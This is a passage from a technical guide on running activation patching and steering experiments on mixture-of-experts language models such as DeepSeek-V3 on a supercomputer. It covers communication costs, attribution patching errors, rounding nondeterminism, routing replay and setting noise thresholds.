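| Writing to the node's own drive | 2 GB/s | 0.4 s | 2.1 s | 3.3 s |

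Code that saves everything on rank 0 normally sends it through one network port. Under tensor parallelism, the eight ranks can use all four ports if each sends an eighth of the stream, as vLLM does between pipeline stages.

Large transfers come close to these network speeds. *Exploring GPU-to-GPU Communication* (2024) reports tests on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with the same kind of GPU node and the same Slingshot network. Transfers of about 1 GB between nodes on the same switch reached 95% of the peak, and those between distant parts of the machine were 1% slower. Inside a node, direct copies reached about 70% of the peak. Sending data between GPUs through CPU memory was up to ten times slower than sending it directly.

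The network is rarely the problem for a single prompt, and in larger studies storage runs out first. Frontier limits a project's working area to 50 TB and deletes files after 90 days. That is enough space for DeepSeek-V3's full residual stream on 57 million tokens, or its expert outputs on 7.5 million. Saving only one layer of the stream raises the limit to about 3.5 billion tokens, roughly as many as Goodfire collected to train its sparse autoencoder.

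### When delays matter more than bandwidth

Every message also has a start-up delay, which on LUMI was about 4 to 6 microseconds (µs) between GPUs on different nodes. A Slingshot port can move 125 KB in 5 µs, so smaller messages take less time to transfer than to start. One token's residual stream at one layer is 14 KB. Sending a 1,000-token DeepSeek-V3 capture as 61,000 such messages, one after another, would take about 0.34 seconds, ten times as long as sending it in one piece.

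Delays add up faster when many ranks take part. Singh, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *The Big Send-off*, model two ways to perform an all-gather over p ranks:

ring: time = α(p − 1) + βm(p − 1)/p

recursive doubling: time = α log₂ p + βm(p − 1)/p

Here α is the delay per message, β is the time per byte and m is the size of the gathered result. In a ring, each rank passes data to its neighbour p − 1 times. In recursive doubling, each rank swaps everything it has with a partner, so its share doubles at every step. With 32 ranks, a delay of 5 µs and a speed of 25 GB/s, the formulas give:

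| Gathered data | Ring | Recursive doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One token at one layer, 14 KB | 156 µs | 26 µs |
| 1,000 tokens at all layers, 874 MB | 34 ms | 34 ms |

The choice of communication library can therefore matter more than the network. Singh and colleagues found that RCCL, AMD's counterpart to NCCL, used only the ring method for all-gathers. Cray-MPICH, the manufacturer's general-purpose library, sent all its data through one of the node's four ports and was about four times slower than RCCL for large all-gathers on small numbers of GPUs. But in the LUMI tests, collective operations under about 32 KB ran up to ten times faster with Cray-MPICH than with RCCL. A hook that shares a probe score may therefore need a different library from one that gathers whole activations.

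Some hooks add a communication step to every layer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, treats such steps as a fixed cost per token:

layers × all-reduces per layer × time per all-reduce

A hook that removes a direction from Llama's inner feed-forward activations requires one extra all-reduce per layer. *Understanding Data Movement in AMD Multi-GPU Systems with Infinity Fabric* (2024) puts the minimum time for this kind of operation inside an MI250X node at 17.4 µs. Over 126 layers, the hook adds at least 2.2 ms per generated token, even though the ranks exchange only one number each time. This slowdown would be hard to notice on two Frontier nodes, where the GPUs need at least 63 ms to read Llama's weights for each token. If the model used tensor parallelism over all 16 GPUs, a ring all-reduce would need 30 steps of about 5 µs each, and the hook would add about 19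 ms per token.

### The cost of sending tokens to experts

Capturing the residual stream adds little to the data that DeepSeek-V3 already moves between GPUs. By NVIDIA's formula, each GPU sends about T·K·h·(EP − 1)/EP values to dispatch its tokens to their experts, where T is the number of tokens on that GPU, K the number of experts per token, h the width of the residual stream and EP the number of GPUs that share the experts. The combine step sends the same amount back. For one token on 32 GPUs at 16 bits per value, this comes to 111 KB per exchange and 12.9 MB over the 116 exchanges in a forward pass. Saving the stream adds less than 7% to that total.

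Yuan, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *X-MoE*, measured this traffic on Frontier while building a training system. They ran one MoE layer with DeepSeek-V3's width, number of experts and experts per token on four nodes. Communication between nodes took up most of the dispatch time, and 54.8% of the vectors sent were redundant, because the software sent a separate copy for each of a token's experts even when several were on the same node.

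Random routing would produce the same percentage. Eight experts picked at random from four nodes fall on 3.6 different nodes on average, so 4.4 of the eight copies are unnecessary. The same calculation for two nodes gives 75.1%, the highest rate Yuan and colleagues report. The waste therefore comes from the number of nodes, not from anything unusual in the model. Their solution sends one copy to each node and duplicates it there. It cut inter-node communication time by 52.5% and made dispatch 1.55 times as fast. DeepSeek's own communication library also avoids the duplicates, but it depends on features of Nvidia GPUs that Frontier does not have.

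The exchanges also become less predictable on more GPUs. Their average time on Frontier was stable from 32 to 256 GPUs and then rose sharply. At 512 and 1,024 GPUs, most exchanges finished within 100 ms, but some took more than 500 ms. Yuan and colleagues suspect that traffic slows down when it leaves a rack, which they say holds up to 256 GPUs, but Oak Ridge's guide lists 128 nodes per cabinet, or 1,024 GPUs. In the LUMI tests, RCCL's all-reduce speed dropped similarly between 256 and 512 GPUs, although distance made little difference on that network, so the communication library may be at least partly responsible.

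Patching experiments can avoid the problem because their runs are independent. A researcher with 1,024 GPUs can run 32 copies of DeepSeek-V3, each on four nodes.

### How many runs a sweep takes

A full sweep patches every candidate activation in turn and runs the model once for each. For one pair of 100-token prompts on DeepSeek-V3, the numbers are:

| What each run patches | Calculation | Runs |
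|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer and position | 61 × 100 | 6,100 |
| One attention head, at all positions | 61 × 128 | 7,808 |
| One routed expert, at all positions | 58 × 256 | 14,848 |
| One attention head at one position | 61 × 128 × 100 | 780,800 |

A sweep over experts at a single token position is much smaller. An expert that neither the donor run nor the receiver run selected for that token contributes zero in both, so patching it changes nothing. That leaves at most 16 experts per layer, eight from each run, so the sweep needs at most 928 patched runs.

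The 6,100-run sweep processes 610,000 tokens. On four Frontier nodes, each GPU takes about 28 ms to read its 45 GB of weights, and a 100-token prompt uses nearly every expert. Running the prompts one at a time would therefore take at least three minutes, plus communication time.

Batching reduces the time spent reading weights because a GPU can use each read for many patched prompts. With 64 prompts per batch, the sweep takes 96 passes instead of 6,100 and spends less than three seconds reading weights. Arithmetic then becomes the main limit. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token, and the X-MoE system reached about 23 trillion operations per second on each GPU when training a 201-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 32 GPUs would finish the sweep in about a minute.

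One sweep is therefore feasible, but a study usually needs many prompt pairs. The first three sweeps in the table total 28,756 runs per pair and would take about eight hours for 100 pairs on the same four nodes. Patching every head at every position would take more than two hours for a single pair.

### Searching in stages and reusing computation

A coarse-to-fine search patches groups of activations first, then examines the groups with the strongest effects. For the residual stream, a researcher could patch blocks of ten positions at every sixth layer, which takes 11 × 10 = 110 runs. Testing all 60 layer-position combinations around each of the five strongest results takes another 300, for a total of 410 runs instead of 6,100. However, two activations in a group can have opposite effects that cancel out, causing the search to discard both.

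Many runs also repeat work. A patch at position 60 cannot affect the first 60 tokens, because each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. The sweep can therefore reuse the keys and values of those 60 tokens from the unpatched run. Averaged over all 100 positions, this avoids about half of the computation. A patch after layer 40 leaves the activations in earlier layers unchanged, so the run can start from the saved residual stream at layer 40. Together the two methods reduce the work to about a quarter.

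vLLM's automatic prefix cache can't do this safely, because it may skip the patched position or reuse edited keys and values. A separate cache salt for every run would prevent any reuse, so the sweep needs its own code that reuses only the tokens before the patch.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch from a few passes. The researcher first chooses a score L for the output, such as the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". For an activation a, the estimate is

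estimated effect = (a_donor − a_receiver) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to a in the receiver run, with one number for each entry of a. If a patch would change two entries by 0.2 and −0.5, and their gradients are 3 and −2, the estimated effect is 0.2 × 3 + (−0.5) × (−2) = 1.6.

The method needs a forward pass for each prompt and one backward pass for the receiver. With frozen weights, the backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is roughly three forward passes. The residual-stream sweep takes about 2,000 times as much compute. The same three passes also provide estimates for heads and experts. The backward pass has to go through every pipeline stage, which requires a training framework instead of vLLM.

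The formula assumes that L changes linearly as the activation moves from its receiver value to its donor value. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases in which the formula misses important components. In the first, an attention weight is close to 0 or 1 and so barely responds to small changes. In the second, positive and negative effects nearly cancel in the gradient. Kramár and colleagues address the first by recomputing the attention weights exactly when patching queries and keys, and the second by randomly dropping parts of the backward pass.

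### Why gradients miss a change of experts

Mixture-of-experts models add a third source of error. As *ProbMoE* (2026) points out, the set of selected experts stays the same while the router's scores vary, then changes abruptly when two experts swap places in the ranking. *Router Drift Control* (2026) derives the gradient for the common case in which a softmax over the selected experts' scores gives the gate weights. With zⱼ as expert j's router score, gⱼ as its gate weight and aⱼ as the effect of its output on L, the gradient is

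gⱼ(aⱼ − Σ gₑaₑ) if expert j is among the selected experts

0 if it is not

where the sum covers the selected experts. Suppose the eighth-ranked expert has a score of 0.52 and the ninth has 0.51. A patch that raises the ninth expert's score by 0.02 brings it into use and pushes the other out. The gradient for the ninth expert's score is zero, so attribution patching predicts nothing from this switch, however different the two experts are.

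Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, tested attribution patching on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B. They replaced selected experts with unselected ones at up to three layers and recorded the change in the score gap between two answers. For Qwen on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the average change was 0.122 and attribution patching's average error was 0.068. When used to pick the five most influential of 32 expert combinations, the method found 54% of them on Qwen and 63% on Gemma, compared with 16% for random choice.

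Better calculus did not solve the problem. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that uses second derivatives at five points between the original and edited states. When later layers were free to choose new experts, its average error on Qwen was 0.0553. When the researchers forced those layers to keep their original experts, the error fell to 0.0002, although the effects themselves were still 91% as large. Using 20 points instead of five made almost no difference with free routing. The reason is that the total change has two parts:

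total change = ∫ f′(t) dt + the sum of the jumps

Here f is the score gap, and t runs from 0 (original) to 1 (edited). Using more points improves the estimate of the integral but not of the jumps, which occur when the selected experts change. The researchers' method estimates the jumps from the router's scores and the outputs of unselected experts. On MMLU-Pro, it reduced the error by 60% for Qwen and 47% for Gemma, but it currently takes more computation than running the patched model.

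Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found a similar problem with integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The scores should add up to the total change in the output. On OLMoE, a small MoE model, the discrepancy was 56% of that change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Holding the experts fixed lowered it to 17% with 200 steps. The rankings were still useful. For 91% of the targets, removing input tokens in order of their scores affected the output more than removing them in random order.

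Gradients are therefore better for choosing which patches to run than for measuring their effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) proposes screening all components with attribution patching, flagging unreliable estimates and using second derivatives to correct only those. For an MoE model, direct patching is a safer correction, since second derivatives also miss the jumps. The saved router scores can help with flagging, because an estimate is less reliable if the last selected expert and the first unselected one have nearly equal selection scores in later layers. To check the remaining activations, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of them and use the results to bound the size of any missed effect. Running the 300 highest-ranked patches, 200 flagged ones and 100 random subsets would take 600 runs, about a tenth of the full residual-stream sweep.

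## Why repeated runs differ and how to set a noise threshold

A patching experiment compares a patched run with an unpatched one, but two unpatched runs of the same prompt can also give different outputs. The cause is usually rounding, and in an MoE model a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. Before attributing a small change in the output to a patch, a researcher needs to know how much the output varies without one.

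### How the order of addition changes a sum

Computers round the result of each addition to the nearest number they can store. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can store only even numbers. Adding 256, 1 and 1 in BF16 gives two different answers:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

In the first line, 257 is halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds it down to 256 both times.

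GPUs reduce the error by computing long sums in the more precise FP32 format and rounding to BF16 at the end. The order of addition still affects the last digits of the FP32 sum. The final rounding usually removes this difference, but if the sum is close to the midpoint between two BF16 values, the difference can change the rounded result by a full BF16 step. Every later layer then starts from slightly different numbers.

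### What changes the order in a sharded run

Changes in batch size are the most common reason repeated runs differ. A September 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab concluded that models give varying answers even with random sampling turned off mainly because the load on the server changes, which changes the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). *CoRun* (2026), a paper on reproducible inference, describes kernels that split one row's sum into several parts when the batch is small, because otherwise much of the GPU would be idle. Splitting the sum changes the order of addition, so four numbers might be added as ((a + b) + c) + d in a large batch and as (a + b) + (c + d) in a batch of one.

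Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to a model 1,000 times and got 80 different completions, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's forum. Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* identifies the model as Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture of experts. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued one way and eight another.

If the batch stays exactly the same, the result usually does too. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that common kernels are deterministic for a given input. Many of these kernels also give a row the same result at any position in the batch, as long as the total batch size is fixed.

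**Tensor parallelism** changes the order of sums across ranks. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to row-split matrices, whose partial sums the ranks add together. Column-split matrices avoid this problem because each rank computes complete entries. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a dense model, in 12 configurations (four tensor-parallel sizes by three batch sizes). On AIME mathematics contest problems, every configuration produced a different output, even with the random seed fixed. Accuracy varied by more than 4 percentage points with tensor-parallel size alone, although the test has only 30 problems, so one answer is worth 3.3 points.

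Changing the number of pipeline stages does not have this effect, because each layer's calculation stays the same. Changing expert parallelism can, because DeepSeek's combine step adds up each remote machine's results before sending them back. Spreading the experts over four machines instead of two therefore groups the same eight outputs differently.

**Number formats** determine how large the rounding differences are. DeepSeek's version of FP8 keeps four significant binary digits, compared with eight in BF16. Donor and receiver runs should therefore use the same formats throughout, not only for dispatch.

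**Expert capacity limits** can cause much larger differences. Some software limits how many tokens each expert processes and skips that expert for the rest. Suppose a batch has 4,096 tokens, each routed to 8 of 256 experts. The average expert receives 128 tokens, and a limit 25% above the average allows 160. If 170 tokens are routed to one expert, it skips ten of them, and which ten may depend on the other prompts in the batch.

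When the limit applies to each rank separately, which tokens are dropped also depends on the sharding layout. With 256 tokens on each of 16 ranks, an expert may accept up to ten tokens from each rank. It could then drop tokens from one rank while having room for more from another. In *MoE Pretraining*, Xin (2026) trained small MoE models and found that per-machine limits on eight processes dropped 1.8% of expert assignments, compared with 1.2% for a single limit over the whole batch. DeepSeek-V3 drops no tokens, so this variation matters mainly with training software or older models.

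### How a near-tie swaps an expert

In a dense model, a small rounding difference normally causes a small change in the next layer. In an MoE model, it can also change which experts run. Suppose a token's eighth- and ninth-ranked experts have selection scores of 0.5210 and 0.5200. A different order of addition lowers the first score by 0.0006 and raises the second by the same amount:

| | Original run | Repeated run |
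|---|---|---|
| Eighth-ranked expert in the original run | 0.5210, selected | 0.5204, not selected |
| Ninth-ranked expert in the original run | 0.5200, not selected | 0.5206, selected |

Suppose the gate weight is 0.1 for whichever of the two experts is selected, and their outputs for one entry of the residual stream are 3.0 and −2.0. When the second expert replaces the first, the contribution changes from 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.30 to 0.1 × (−2.0) = −0.20, a difference of 0.50. If the experts' scores had moved by 0.0006 without changing order, the gate weight would have changed by about 0.1% and the contribution by about 0.0003.

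According to *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the selected set of experts can't change if every score's error is less than half the gap between the scores of the last selected expert and the first unselected one. In the example, half the gap is 0.0005, so an error of 0.0006 can cause a swap. DeepSeek-V3 has a second boundary, between the fourth- and fifth-best expert groups, and a near-tie there can lead to several experts being replaced at once.

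### How often selections change

Three papers compared expert choices for the same text on different software or hardware. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated answers to 2,048 math problems in SGLang, then processed the same tokens in Megatron, the training library. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly compared two engines. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) compared AMD GPUs with reference hardware.

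| Source | Model | Changed selections |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | about 10% of routing decisions; 94% of tokens in at least one layer |
| *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch* | a model with 24 MoE layers | 3.69 layers per token on average; 92% of tokens in at least one layer |
| *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch* | OLMoE | 0.5% in the first layer; 15–18% in the last three |

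The increase with depth in OLMoE is expected because each changed selection alters the input to every later router. In the first layer, 65% of the changed selections occurred where the scores of the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts were within one BF16 step of each other, although only 2.8% of all positions were that close. Using more precise arithmetic only on the AMD side lowered first-layer agreement to about 93%, so using the same precision in both runs can matter more than using a higher one.

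These rates probably overstate the variation in a typical patching study, which runs everything in one engine on one kind of GPU. Direct figures for that case are scarce. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how changes in the batch affected the text from dense and MoE models but did not record which experts changed. In a separate test in the same book, switching the attention software inside one engine changed the text for 39% to 55% of prompts, so a study should keep the attention software fixed too.

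Near-ties may be more common in models with many experts. Xin increased the number of experts from 8 to 64 while keeping the total and active size the same. Early in training, near-ties (gaps under 1% of the spread of a token's router scores) made up 2.7% of decisions with 8 experts and 23.3% with 64. The models had at most 117 million parameters, so these percentages may not hold for DeepSeek-V3, which has 256 experts. When Xin changed the parallel layout during training, models with more experts ended with more changed selections, but their outputs differed no more than those of models with fewer experts. Xin suggests that small experts are largely interchangeable.

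Counting changed experts is a poor substitute for measuring the output. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch*, the typical difference in a token's output scores (one standard deviation) was 0.240 when both engines chose the same experts everywhere and 0.457 when their choices differed in seven or more layers. Much of the noise was therefore present even when the experts matched. Differences in expert choice may not have caused the rest, since larger rounding errors could both change more experts and increase the output differences.

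The router's precision is easy to control. In *FP8-RL* (2026), an FP8 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B differed most from the BF16 original when the router also used FP8. Keeping the router in BF16 removed much of the extra difference, and using FP32 helped little more.

### Batch-invariant inference and its cost

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order for every batch size. With them, all 1,000 completions in the earlier experiment were identical. They are slower because an order that suits a large batch may use a GPU poorly for a small one. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, quoted in mbgsec's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds, a first deterministic version took 55, and one with better attention kernels took 42.

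SGLang and vLLM now offer a batch-invariant mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports the performance overhead of SGLang's first version, and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes the current one. vLLM's mode, described in *Batch Invariance*, is still in beta. Zhang and colleagues developed kernels that also give the same result for different tensor-parallel sizes.

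| Option | Added running time | MoE models | Tensor parallelism | Expert parallelism across machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang, first version | 24–46% with two attention backends (average 34%), 45–55% with a third | no | one or two GPUs | no |
| SGLang, current | not stated | yes, including Qwen3-30B-A3B | not stated | not stated |
| vLLM | not stated | yes, including DeepSeek-V3 | yes | not stated |
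| Zhang and colleagues | 22–63% | not tested | yes, with the same result on 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs | not tested |

SGLang's first version worked on two GPUs because a + b always equals b + a. With three or more ranks, the additions can be grouped differently, which can change the rounded sum. vLLM solves this by fixing the order of the additions in the all-reduce. Its method requires the size of each all-reduce to be a multiple of 16 bytes, which both running examples satisfy. It supports AMD's gfx90a architecture, which Frontier's MI250X cards use.

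Fixing the order of additions within one layout doesn't guarantee the same result in another. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B in 12 configurations and, with batch-invariant kernels alone, got an average of 7.87 different outputs. Their solution adds numbers in a fixed tree, such as (a + b) + (c + d), whether the four terms are on one GPU, two or four. With this change, all 12 configurations gave the same output.

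None of these options is documented to support the sixteen-GPU DeepSeek arrangement, which combines data-parallel attention with expert parallelism across two machines. vLLM's development list, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, lists data-parallel support as out of scope. Researchers should also test supported models on their own hardware, because Yang, In and Zhang (2025) found in *Batch-invariance* that the small models they tried with vLLM's first release were not batch-invariant. They did not test the model that vLLM's developers had used.

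A method with less overhead is to give every run the same total batch size by adding filler prompts, as *CoRun* does by padding. This works well for many ordinary kernels. But in an MoE layer, the number of tokens per expert still depends on the other prompts, and some kernels may adapt to that number. Using the same filler prompts each time reduces this risk.

Even in a perfectly reproducible run, the router can score two experts almost equally. A patch that shifts those scores slightly may then swap one expert for the other, and the same swap will occur on every repeat. A stable measurement therefore does not show that the copied information caused the effect.

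### Routing replay

Routing replay records which experts are selected in one run and forces another run to use them. Ma and colleagues developed their version, Rollout Routing Replay, for reinforcement learning, where one engine generates answers and another uses them to update the model. If the two engines select different experts, the update changes experts that did not produce the answer.

Their method replays the selections but recalculates the gate weights. With Iᵢ equal to 1 if expert i was among the recorded choices and 0 otherwise, and sᵢ as its router score in the new run, the gate weight is

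gᵢ = Iᵢ exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ Iⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose the first run selected experts A and B. In the new run, A, B and C have scores of 2.000, 1.000 and 1.001, so the router would choose A and C. Replay keeps A and B but computes their gate weights from the new scores, giving 0.73 and 0.27.

Ma and colleagues measured the effect with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, replay reduced the divergence between SGLang and Megatron from 0.0015 to 0.00075. The divergence for the dense Qwen3-8B was 0.00064, so replay removed most of the gap between the two models. Replay also made tokens with very different probabilities in the two engines ten times rarer. In one training setup, reinforcement learning collapsed after 60 steps without replay but stayed stable for all 180 steps with it, and the best average mathematics score rose from 62.2 to 71.8. Replay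 added 3.45% to the time per token.

Other training projects have adopted the method. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important MoE-specific change for stable reinforcement learning. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system built around SGLang, includes it as an option, but it is off in the reference run for GLM-5.2. Miles stores each expert choice as a 32-bit integer, so 1,000 tokens of DeepSeek-V3 take about 2 MB. *RoutePack* (2026) notes that the records contain logical expert numbers, so load balancing does not invalidate them.

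A patching study can use replay to make the patched run use the same experts as the unpatched receiver run. For DeepSeek-V3, a hook on the token's own rank would overwrite the selected expert numbers before the software calculates the gate weights. Both runs need the same tokens in the same positions, so for a generated answer the researcher should supply the same text to both. Prefix caching should be off because vLLM skips cached tokens, which would then be missing from the record.

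Replay can also test whether changed expert selections cause a difference between runs. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (2026) records the experts chosen by a low-precision model and forces those choices in the full-precision version. If the changed selections caused the low-precision model's errors, the full-precision model should make most of them too. In a patching study, replay removes any effect that depends on a change of experts, including real effects of the patch, so a replayed run should accompany the ordinary patched run.

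### Setting the threshold

The noise threshold should apply to the same output score that the patching experiment uses, such as the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Scoring fixed answers is better than comparing generated text, because one changed token can alter everything after it.

1. **Repeat the unpatched run in an identical batch.** The score should be the same or nearly so. If it is not, an uncontrolled setting or a nondeterministic kernel is adding noise.
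2. **Patch the run with its own activations.** This should also leave the score unchanged, apart from rounding. A larger change points to an error in the hook, such as an edit to the wrong row or a vector added on every rank before the all-reduce.
3. **Vary the batch.** Run the prompt alone and with different companions, using the batch sizes planned for the sweep.
4. **Vary the sharding layout.** For example, run Llama 3.1 405B with tensor parallelism over 8 and 16 ranks, or DeepSeek-V3 with its experts spread over 16 and 32.
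5. **Apply random patches of the same size.** These show how much the score changes when a patch disturbs the router without copying meaningful information.

In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) used the first, second and fifth checks on nine MoE models. Their unpatched reruns never changed a model's verdict. For the random patches, they replaced the difference between donor and receiver with a random vector of the same length at each position and layer.

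Suppose ten unpatched runs across several batches and layouts give these scores:

2.31, 2.28, 2.35, 2.30, 2.33, 2.12, 2.29, 2.34, 2.32, 2.30

The unpatched scores range from 2.12 to 2.35, a difference of 0.23, so a patch that changes the score by 0.20 does not pass. The standard deviation is 0.065 for a single run and 0.09 for the difference between two runs, so the same patch would pass a threshold of two standard deviations, or 0.18. The observed range is a safer threshold than a formula that assumes a bell curve, because expert swaps can occasionally cause large jumps. The run at 2.12 might contain one. If random patches change the score by up to 0.30, the threshold should be 0.30.

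Ten unpatched runs are too few for a sweep of 6,100 patches, because some patches will exceed their range by chance. Running 200 unpatched controls would add only about 3% to the sweep's compute. The researcher should then repeat the strongest patches in new batches and in a second layout, comparing each with an unpatched run under the same conditions. The threshold applies only to that prompt pair and output score, since another prompt may have near-ties in different layers.

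Recording which experts were selected in every run helps explain the remaining effects. If an effect appears only in some batches and disappears under routing replay, the likely cause is a near-tie between router scores. If it recurs in every batch and layout but disappears under replay, the patch probably works by changing which experts are selected.

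## What patching and steering experiments show when expert selection can change

A residual-stream patch in an MoE model changes the vector that later layers process, and it may also change which experts process it. An ordinary patching experiment measures the combined effect of both changes. If the model's answer shifts, the copied vector may have carried relevant information, or it may only have routed the token to different experts.

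### Free and fixed routing

Let h be the receiver's vector at the patched position, h′ the vector after the patch, and E(h) the experts that later layers select when they start from h. L is the output score, again "Paris" minus "Rome". The patch then has two effects that a researcher can measure:

total effect = L(h′, E(h′)) − L(h, E(h))

fixed-routing effect = L(h′, E(h)) − L(h, E(h))

Researchers measure the total effect by applying the patch and letting expert selection change in response. They measure the fixed-routing effect by applying the patch but using routing replay to keep the unpatched run's experts. They can also measure a routing-only effect by leaving the vector unchanged and imposing the patched run's experts.

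Suppose one later MoE layer determines the whole change in the score. Each token uses two experts, and each selected expert has a gate weight of 0.5. Before weighting, the experts' outputs would add these amounts to the score:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver's vector | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Patched vector | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

The router selects A and B for the receiver's vector, but A and C for the patched one.

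| Run | Experts | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | A, B | 0.3 | |
| Patched, free routing | A, C | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Patched, fixed routing | A, B | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| Receiver's vector, patched run's experts | A, C | −0.2 | −0.5 |

With free routing, the patch seems to do almost nothing. With fixed routing, it clearly moves the score towards "Paris". The fixed-routing and routing-only effects add up to +0.1, but the total effect is −0.1, because expert C responds less to the patch than expert B does. Subtracting one of these two effects from the total therefore does not give the other.

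Fixing the routing can mean keeping only the selected experts while the model recalculates their gate weights, or keeping the gate weights too. Recalculating the weights still lets the router respond a little to the patch, so a study should state which method it used.

Published results differ on how much rerouting matters. In the attribution-patching study by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, swapping experts still had 91% of its effect when later layers kept their original experts, so rerouting contributed little on average. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rerouting mattered much more in Mixtral 8x7B. Four existing steering methods worked poorly in that model when routing could change, but recovered much of their effect when the model had to keep the experts it would have selected without steering. Rerouting there worked against the steering vector, as in the example.

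### Whether fixed routing is a fair test

Fixed routing can force an expert to process a vector that the router would have sent elsewhere. The expert learned from the tokens it received in training, so its output for a very different vector may be meaningless. An effect measured under fixed routing could then come from a state that the model never reaches on its own.

Free routing shares this weakness. Du and colleagues note that replacing an activation can by itself move a model away from its natural states. After a patch, the router receives a vector that combines two prompts, and its choice of experts for that vector is no more natural than the vector. The fixed-routing effect also measures something narrower, which is what the patch would do if the same experts processed it. This can be useful to know even if the model would never run that way.

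A researcher can check how unusual the forced combination is by looking at where the router ranks each forced expert in the patched run. If an expert ranks ninth, just below the eight the router would select, rounding alone might have caused it to be selected. If it ranks 200th out of 256, its output is much less trustworthy. Forcing the same experts during a random patch of equal size shows how much disruption the forcing causes.

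RARE avoids the problem at the edited layer by removing the part of a steering vector that the router can detect. If the vector is at right angles to every expert's router weights eᵢ, it leaves all the scores unchanged, and the model selects the same experts without being forced. With Q as a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning all the eᵢ, the projected vector is

v′ = v − QQᵀv

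Suppose a router has two experts with weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the steering vector is (0.3, −0.2, 0.5). Projecting out the router weights leaves (0, 0, 0.5), which changes neither expert's score. In a large model, this removes only a small share of the residual stream's dimensions, such as at most 256 of 7,168 (3.6%) in DeepSeek-V3, but those directions may still matter to the behaviour in question.

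Later layers can still reroute the token, because the edited vector passes through attention and other nonlinear steps. RARE therefore runs the prompt once without steering and saves each router's input. During the steered run, at selected later layers, it applies the same projection to the difference between the router's current input and the saved one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six models. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the models preferred the true answer 41.0% of the time without steering and 42.2% with an ordinary steering method. RARE raised this to 58.6% with the best of five ways of computing the steering vector. Much of that gain came from the choice of vector, since the simplest way, taking a difference of averages, reached only 46.5%.

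The fact-editing results have a bigger problem, because the edits also changed related facts. The aim was to make a model prefer one false statement, such as a wrong location for a landmark, without disturbing those facts. RARE made the model prefer the false statement in 96.3% of cases, compared with 28.8% for ordinary steering, but the model's accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 85.0% to 22.9%. An intervention that overwrites most neighbouring facts is too imprecise to show where a model stores one of them. The Mixtral test is better evidence about routing because it kept the steering methods the same and changed only which experts the model used.

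### Whether routing changes carry the relevant information

If changing the routing changes the answer, it is tempting to conclude that the router's information caused the new answer. RouteVerify tests this directly, using 290 pairs of solutions to maths problems. In each pair, the two solutions are identical up to a certain step, which is correct in one and contains the first error in the other. The model has to judge that step as CORRECT or INCORRECT. Its preference is the margin

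M = average log probability per token of "INCORRECT" − the same for "CORRECT"

so a positive M favours INCORRECT. Without any edits, the nine models judged 57% to 79% of the steps correctly.

Du and colleagues patched the router scores, the output of the MoE block or the residual stream after the block at various layers and tokens, without changing the receiver's text. They then calculated two measures.

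T measures how far judgments move when the two solutions in a pair exchange activations:

T = ½ (change in M for the correct solution − change in M for the wrong one)

T can be positive even when the judgment does not follow the donor. Suppose M is −2 for the correct solution and +2 for the wrong one, and the patch disrupts the model's computation so much that both become 0. The first change is +2 and the second is −2, so T is 2. Any other patch that moved both values to 0 would have given the same T.

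D avoids this by keeping the receiver the same and comparing two donors from another problem:

D = M with activations from a wrong step − M with activations from a correct step

In the example, M is 0 with either donor, so D is 0. A positive D means the receiver's judgment depends on whether the donor step was correct.

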